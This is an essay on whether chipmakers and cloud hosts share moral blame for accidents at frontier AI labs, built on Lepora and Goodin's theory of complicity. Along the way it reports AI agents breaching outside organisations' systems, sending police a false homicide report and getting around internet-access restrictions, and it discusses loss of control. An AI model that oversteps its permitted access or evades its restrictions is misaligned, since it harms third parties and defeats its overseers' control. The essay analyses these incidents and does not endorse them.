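Anthropic has had similar failures. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of its models also sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report that month, which Anthropic revealed in October. *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. Mascellino also lists Meta among the companies with incidents.

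Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said in September that the records showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own. His account still damages the labs, because it means they gave powerful agents instructions without understanding what the agents would do to carry them out. If he is wrong, the labs were running agents they could not control. In both cases, responsibility begins with the company that set up the test.

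These incidents also do not fit neatly under misuse by the approved buyer. The harm came from OpenAI testing its models, which is an ordinary activity that labs need compute for, and OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face. In the pesticide example, this is closer to the seepage into the groundwater than to the residue the factory tipped into the river.

### How the labs responded

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Many companies would have released only a short legal statement. The labs' reports often include embarrassing details, as thezvi acknowledges, and his criticisms would be harder to make without these disclosures. Disclosing failures, even late, is a sign of good governance because it gives suppliers, regulators and rivals a chance to respond.

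OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After an agent in another training run got around restrictions on internet access on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, though it decides for itself when that is. These pauses must have been expensive, and they show that a lab in a competitive race can stop. But OpenAI needed the second pause about a month after announcing the first, which suggests that the first repairs were not enough.

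The clearest success for internal testing was GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Shelving a model protects customers and the public from it, but does less about the danger Apollo describes, which comes from models that a lab trains and uses internally.

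Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment (getting the model to do what its developers intend). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to join them.

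Anthropic also plans to try a voluntary 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A lab that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which may be a good reason to start small and is also the best argument for making every lab wait. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, notes that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules on November 30.

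Axios reported that month that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei confirmed part of the report. Such employees know more than any supplier could learn from public documents, though the report does not show how many hold these views or whether the people who disagree know just as much.

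### What the leaders say about the danger

Arms firms and their customers rarely describe the customers as dangerous, but the leaders of AI labs do describe their labs that way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of a model. He thinks the risks can be made "very small" if companies build the technology carefully and governments oversee it well. But he calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants the industry to slow down.

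Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, went further in a memo published the same day. They argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for requiring labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

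None of these labs proposes to stop. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. The promise is also hard to rely on because Anthropic recently dropped a more specific one from its policy.

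Some critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Sacks implied this when he alleged regulatory capture, and Trump has played down the wider concerns about AI. Warning that a product is dangerous can also make it sound valuable to investors. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and the labs have recently lost time by delaying models out of caution.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better reason for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative. In their view, people would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and ordinary precautions such as monitoring and limited access can do much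 to keep it under control.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems though nobody had decided to trust them with access, which is a problem for an argument that relies on people granting power gradually. Ordinary precautions had also failed. But Hugging Face noticed the attack, the attack ended, and it was far less serious than the catastrophes the labs' leaders fear. Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and its leaders worry mainly about models they have not yet built.

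If the sceptics are right, the labs are ordinary technology companies with an uneven safety record, and contracts, security teams and courts already handle the main kinds of risk from their work. If the leaders are right, the greatest danger comes from training and using ever more capable models, which is what the labs buy compute to do. A lab could then cause harm by using compute as intended, while obeying every law that now applies to it.

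## Does the labs' standing clear their compute suppliers?

A lab that causes harm while obeying the law and using its servers as agreed will pass any check of its credentials. How far a lab's good standing clears its suppliers therefore depends partly on how much danger such checks can remove.

### Vetting a thousand buyers and vetting five

Suppose a seller has 1,000 would-be buyers, 20 of whom intend to do harm, and its vetting catches 18. If those 20 are the only source of danger and each is equally dangerous, vetting cuts the risk by 90 percent.

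Suppose five frontier labs want to buy compute. All five are registered and sincere, but each has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident in the ordinary course of training its models. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 10 percent. The seller can vet all five labs carefully without lowering that chance, because it is checking for bad intentions and these labs have none.

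A supplier could object that real labs are not equally risky. Suppose instead one lab has a 6 percent chance of an accident and the other four have 1 percent each. The overall chance is again about 10 percent, but it falls to about 4 percent if the riskiest lab gets no compute from anyone. To identify that lab, the seller would have to compare how the five test and contain their models. Current checks have a different purpose. Nvidia screens buyers against export restrictions, and the US Commerce Department says it vets Chinese buyers of American chips for military ties, according to TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea*.

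The labs' standing is poor evidence that supplying them is safe. A supplier might still be blameless, because people are not responsible for every risk they fail to reduce.

### A question few writers have taken up

Few authors have asked whether a chipmaker or cloud host shares responsibility for what a frontier lab does, and most of the argument about AI accidents is about developers. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, describes an unlikely coalition that wants AI companies held legally responsible for systems that hack other people's computers. In The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, legal experts name the developer as the most obvious target for a lawsuit, followed by the company that deployed the AI agent and even the company the agent broke into. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*,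 reports a California lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, is one of the few people to have directly discussed chipmakers' responsibility. He told The Daily Upside, in *Nvidia Eyes AI Guardrails Patent as Chip Sales Soar*, that it is hard to say how much they have, because AI is "not something that clearly has a destructive side to it". Van Ho (2026), in *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, is much more definite about the responsibility of companies that supply chips, software or cloud services, but she writes about military customers. Heim and colleagues discuss what governments could require of cloud companies, but not what responsibilities those companies have without such requirements.

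*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers and found that dividing a system into modules can dilute responsibility. People take responsibility for the component they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The finding explains how a chip designer could sincerely feel that a lab's accident has nothing to do with chips, but it does not show that the designer is wrong.

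*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody in the chain sees the whole system, so giving one party every duty would make it liable for things it could neither know nor control. Nvidia could cite that argument against being held responsible for a model's behavior. But the argument also counts against giving the lab every duty, at least where a supplier knows or controls something that matters.

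### How Lepora and Goodin weigh complicity

The general theory of complicity is more useful here. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, whether the helper is responsible for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Lepora and Goodin use "badness" to describe an act, and they separate it from the blameworthiness of the person who does it. In one of their examples, Jim kills a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress. The distinction matters for the legitimate-customer defense because a buyer's good character may reduce the buyer's own blame for a disaster, but it doesn't make the disaster less bad, and the supplier's blame depends on how bad the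 disaster is.

A supplier is responsible for contributing to a wrong only if it acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that it might be contributing to the act and that the act was wrong. It should have known something only if it could have found it out and doing so was worth the time and effort. A supplier therefore can't excuse itself by declining to ask, though it isn't to blame for missing what no inquiry would have revealed.

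The size of a contribution depends mainly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. This is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the helper's act is essential. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a lab can carry out a reckless training run only on host A's servers, a 30 percent chance that it can do so only on host B's, and a 20 percent chance that it could use either host. Host A's centrality is 50 percent and host B's is 30 percent. The likelihood that someone else would have made the sale can reduce a supplier's centrality, but centrality falls to zero only if a replacement was certain. A contribution also weighs more if it is close to the harm or cannot be reversed.

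Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes a helper more blameworthy, but a helper who knowingly contributes can be to blame without it. In the terms of the old legal dispute, Lepora and Goodin reject Learned Hand's requirement that the helper want the crime to succeed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, writes their view as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

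Under the formula, someone with no responsibility deserves no blame, however much they contributed. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, for example, contributes a lot to the robbery but deserves no blame for it. Nobody can measure contribution and responsibility well enough to calculate a supplier's blame, but the formula helps identify which facts would change the answer.

Some philosophers would classify the teller differently from Lepora and Goodin. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy, which seems to rule out blameless accomplices. For compute suppliers, the disagreement is mostly about the label, since a supplier with an adequate excuse is blameless on either view.

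### Three suppliers of one lab

Suppose a lab trains a powerful model with safeguards far weaker than the danger requires. No law forbids this, but assume for now that it is reckless and therefore wrong. A chipmaker sold the chips. Two cloud hosts together rent the lab all the capacity it uses. One owns a quarter of the lab, and the other has no stake in it.

| Factor | Chipmaker | Cloud host with a stake | Cloud host without a stake |
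|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Same for all three | Same for all three | Same for all three |
| Knowledge | Knows what a very large order is for, learns little afterward | Can see the scale of a run, and can ask questions as an investor | Can see the scale of a run |
| Centrality | High if the lab depends on its chips | High if the lab cannot easily move | High if the lab cannot easily move |
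| Closeness and control | Controls only future deliveries | Can stop the run | Can stop the run |
| Shared purpose | Wants to sell more chips | Gains if the lab's models succeed | Wants the rent |

The chipmaker's position varies most from lab to lab. Kantrowitz wrote in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (April 2026) that only OpenAI, of the three leading labs, relied on Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on "fairly mundane capacity". On that evidence, Nvidia mattered much more to OpenAI's work than to Anthropic's. But a chipmaker is further from the harm than a host, since it delivered the hardware months or years earlier and can't switch it off.

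The two hosts differ mainly in purpose, and that difference is easy to overstate. Lepora and Goodin are concerned with sharing a *wrongful* purpose. A host that owns a quarter of a lab doesn't want an accident any more than the lab does, and an accident could wipe out its investment. But it may share the wish to build a more powerful model sooner than is safe. Ownership alone gives a supplier a motive, and how it uses its influence shows its purpose. If the recklessness consists in putting speed and profit ahead of other people's safety, an investor shares some of that purpose when it presses for speed, but not when it presses for more testing.

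The host with a stake is therefore the most to blame if it uses its influence badly, and has the best chance to do something useful. The other two are harder to rank. A chipmaker the lab can't replace could be more to blame than a host it could replace in a week, but a host that watched the run and could have stopped it might be more to blame than a chipmaker with several competitors.

Real companies don't fit the columns neatly. Nvidia's planned investment in Anthropic came with what Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* (2026) calls a deep technology partnership to optimize each other's systems. That moves Nvidia toward the middle column. The legitimate-customer defense does not apply when Google trains its own frontier models in its own data centers, because there is no separate buyer to take the blame.

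### How the cases and the UN scale compare

American courts would probably clear all three suppliers on these facts. The wholesaler in *Direct Sales* was helping a doctor break the law, but this lab is breaking no law. The opioid distributors had a legal duty to examine orders, but no law requires compute suppliers to examine training runs. *Taamneh* would help a host that serves every customer on the same terms, but it would help less if the host had built a data center to a lab's specifications, because that relationship is hardly passive.

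The cases still support the ranking to some extent. Courts held it against sellers if they profited from the buyer's wrongful trade, promoted the goods or kept control after delivery, and the host with a stake comes closest to doing all three. The legal result could also change if a lab's agents broke hacking laws and a host kept supplying the same tests after learning what had happened. The intent those laws require would be hard to prove because, according to The Indian Express, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

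The UN scale applies even if no law was broken. If the reckless run injured people, all three suppliers would be at least directly linked to the harm, and the host with a stake would be closest to contributing to it. If that host took no steps to reduce the risk, its power over the lab and its ability to end its own part in the run would count against it. The lab's reputation would matter only as evidence of how predictable the harm was.

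### When the seller knows what the chips are for

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, made the suppliers' case most clearly in London in October 2026, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, in an interview The Straits Times ran as *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said he would talk to the customer first, and added that Nvidia does not run other people's companies, that there is a limit to how far it judges their use of its products, and that its technology is "general-purpose".

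On another occasion, Jensen Huang called it stupid to compare Nvidia's chips to atomic bombs. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, according to Tom's Hardware in *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. He is right that the comparison is poor if it means that chips are dangerous in themselves. People use them to play games and forecast the weather, and Nvidia learns almost nothing about a buyer's intentions from the sale of one graphics card.

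But a product's many uses protect a seller only while the seller doesn't know which one the buyer intends. The size of a frontier lab's order removes most of that doubt, as the size of the morphine orders did in *Direct Sales*, although training a model is legal.

Critics of the compute suppliers have to explain why hardly anyone would call a power company complicit, even though a training run needs electricity as much as it needs chips. One difference is that a regulated utility usually has to serve every customer on published terms, which makes its contribution less voluntary. It also doesn't adapt its electricity to a particular lab's models. Nvidia, by contrast, can choose its customers, and its engineers work with some of them on their systems. The cloud hosts of frontier labs are major business partners that plan data centers around those labs. A host that only rented standard machines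 to anyone who paid would be more like the power company.

### Can a supplier judge a lab's safety?

A cloud company trying to judge whether a lab's new model is safe would face a problem that the lab's own researchers have not solved. METR and other specialist evaluators need months of access and still disagree about what they find. Suppliers, with fewer experts and less access, would probably do this work badly. They might cut off a careful lab for honestly reporting its failures and keep supplying one that had hidden them.

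This is a good argument against making suppliers into safety inspectors, but it is less persuasive as a reason for them to form no view, because they can use other people's findings. A bank financing a bridge doesn't check the engineer's calculations, but it can ask whether the engineer is qualified and whether an independent engineer has reviewed them. A host can ask a lab who evaluated its last model, what the evaluators were allowed to see and what changed as a result.

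In a September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, Huang supported third-party safety auditors. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verifying its products, while most labs put 80 percent of theirs into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip. If he can compare his customers' priorities with Nvidia's, he can also ask them when they plan to change.

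Nvidia has shown that it can turn customers away when it sees good reason. According to a July report in the *Financial Times*, it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its existing customers there failed the first round. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*, a Czech article, notes that the report relied on three anonymous sources and that rejected firms could apply again. The list was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, which is far easier to define than unsafe AI. SMARTmania adds that there is still no indication of how Nvidia would recognize an unsafe developer. Until it has criteria, its staff cannot apply Huang's promise to actual customers.

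### Leaving the decision to regulators

Suppliers also have a respectable reason to want governments to decide. A handful of companies control most of the world's large-scale compute. If they agreed among themselves which labs could train frontier models, they would be governing the industry without having been elected. Some would also be judging their own competitors. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power and builds models that compete with Anthropic's. A decision to cut off a rival's computing power for safety reasons would be hard to distinguish from an attempt to hold the rival back.

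Suppliers that jointly refused to serve a lab might also face an antitrust lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that several labs were facing one for agreeing to slow down together. Each supplier would face less legal risk if it set its own conditions and applied them equally to every large customer, including its own research division.

No official approves training runs, so a compute supplier that relies on the government to judge the danger is in practice relying on the lab. A supplier could fairly argue that Congress has chosen not to require licenses and that companies should be free to do what the law allows. That argument concerns what the supplier may lawfully do, but it gives the supplier no reason to think that anyone has weighed the danger.

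Huang does not want a new regulator. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in September that no new laws were necessary. He told Klein that existing laws should be applied and that labs releasing unsafe products risk civil and even criminal liability. This is at least consistent with his view that the labs are "companies with agency", which should stop when they need to and pay for the damage if they don't.

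Liability of that kind works best when the damage is small enough to pay for. A lab could probably compensate a company its agents had hacked, but not the victims of an engineered pandemic, who would be dead before a court heard the case. For that sort of accident, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak substitute for someone checking beforehand.

### If the risk is reasonable

Much of the argument so far depends on the assumption that the training run was reckless. The suppliers' best reply is that training frontier models is a reasonable risk. Complicity requires a wrong, so if the risk is reasonable, they have nothing to be complicit in. This would clear the chipmaker and both hosts, however much they knew and however many shares they owned.

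The reply may also be correct. People accept some danger from aviation and chemistry because the benefits are large, and powerful AI could speed up medical research. The accidents of 2026 did limited damage, and a supplier could add that a careful lab in the lead is safer than a careless one. Lepora and Goodin would count that last point as a lesser-evil justification, but they think a contributor should still admit that the lesser evil is an evil.

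Whether the risk is reasonable depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which might be worth accepting if the model is likely to save thousands of lives. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths and the run looks indefensible. Experts' estimates of dangers of this kind differ by more than a factor of 100, so careful people can reach opposite conclusions. Expected tolls also leave out whether the people at risk agreed to the risk and whether they share in the benefits.

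The lab's standing as a reputable American company does not help anyone decide between those estimates. A supplier that gives this reply has given up the legitimate-customer defense and is defending the training itself, just as the pesticide wholesaler had to defend the pesticide. It then needs some evidence about the training. Saying that it believes the risk is reasonable, and explaining what it looked at, would be a serious answer, even to someone who disagreed with it.

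### What the public warnings prove

Critics say compute suppliers can't claim ignorance, because the labs' own leaders have described the danger in public. More than 1,300 lab employees have also signed a letter saying each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein asked Huang about the letter, Huang rejected the premise and said nobody was forcing the labs to release untested products. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so it can also learn about one of the year's worst incidents from the staff who dealt with it.

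Lepora and Goodin require a contributor to know that the act is wrong as well as that they may be contributing to it. Amodei warns that AI is dangerous but says that a careful company is right to build it. A supplier who believes both claims has learned of a danger but has no reason yet to conclude that its customer is acting wrongly. It does have a reason to find out whether the customer is being as careful as it says.

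Huang believes much less of it. He told Axios that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026), and in September he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). He told Klein that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was irresponsible to speak of a 10 percent chance of societal destruction, and pointed out that Hinton had once wrongly advised people to stop training radiologists. That mistake is a fair reason to discount Hinton's forecasts but a weak reason to put the risk at zero, particularly for someone whose company sells the chips.

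If Huang is sincere, he lacks the knowledge that makes a helper complicit, unless he could and should have known better. A supplier may disagree with its customers about the danger after looking into it. Its excuse is weaker if it dismisses the danger without looking, because it profits from doing so. Huang accepts what would follow if he were wrong about the facts, since he told Klein that if labs had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

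### Which way the leverage runs

Critics also point to the suppliers' investments in the labs. A supplier with a stake in a lab can sell its shares or complain, as any shareholder can, but it can also slow down the lab's next data center.

The leverage may work against safety, though. *OpenAI Shows Us the Money*, an online discussion of the company's data center deals, raises the worry that OpenAI depends so heavily on Nvidia that it may be reluctant to talk about AI risk for fear of getting fewer chips. A supplier in that position affects how its customers handle safety, whether or not it intends to. If Huang calls fears about AI risk nonsense, a lab that needs his chips might reasonably wonder how he would react to a public warning.

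Competition between suppliers weakens their leverage too. Anthropic came to rely mainly on chips designed by Google and Amazon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that Huang took the blame for letting Anthropic turn to Nvidia's rivals and vowed not to let it happen again. A supplier that eager to win a lab's business is unlikely to ask awkward questions, since a rival may ask fewer. Competition also makes each supplier less central to what the lab does and is a good argument for rules that apply to all suppliers, but it does not stop a supplier from learning what its customer is doing.

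### Asking, watching and responding

The labs' standing is a good answer to the charge that their suppliers are equipping criminals, and it lets suppliers presume that a lab is not lying about who it is. It does little to answer the concern that frontier training is itself dangerous. As long as serious people disagree about whether that training is reckless, the evidence does not justify calling Nvidia or Microsoft complicit in it. But a supplier that might be contributing to something terrible ought to make some effort to find out whether it is, and to decide what it would do if so.

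All three kinds of supplier have a duty to ask questions, and it is the easiest duty to meet. Before a very large order, a supplier can ask what the lab plans to train, which results would make it stop and whether an outside evaluator will see the model during development. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed identity checks and record keeping mainly for cloud companies, but left open whether to include hardware makers and companies that use their own compute. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, went further in 2023, proposing that the United States make every buyer of Nvidia's chips agree to at least the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made at the White House (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*).

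Hosts must do most of the monitoring. They can check the size of a training run against what the lab told them, but they would miss a great deal. For example, billing records would probably not have revealed that agents in an OpenAI test were attacking Hugging Face. A chipmaker sees even less, but it can read incident reports and evaluators' findings, and notice when a customer stops publishing them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that recording one company as the owner of an AI system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The host controls the machines, so it remains responsible for what it can see on them, even though the lab is responsible for the model.

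Suppliers' own interests get in the way most when they have to respond to harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) sorts the ways people can respond to harm from AI supply chains into the four categories in its title. Even a supplier that owes an accident's victims no reparation can help prevent the next accident. If a supplier had asked what OpenAI was changing during its first pause in August 2026, and had delayed its next expansion of capacity until it got a convincing answer, its response would have been proportionate to what it knew, though it might not have prevented the next lapse a month later.

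A host that owns a large part of a lab should settle such questions before an accident, and should keep the people who decide them apart from the people who manage the investment. Nvidia has put money into safety, including $250 million worth of computing time for British research. It also sells tools for monitoring and isolating AI agents, which could make labs safer but also give Nvidia another product to sell them. Huang's promise to Bloomberg is less reliable than a published policy because it may not outlast his time in the job. According to Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, Nvidia's board rehired him in November only under pressure from President Trump.
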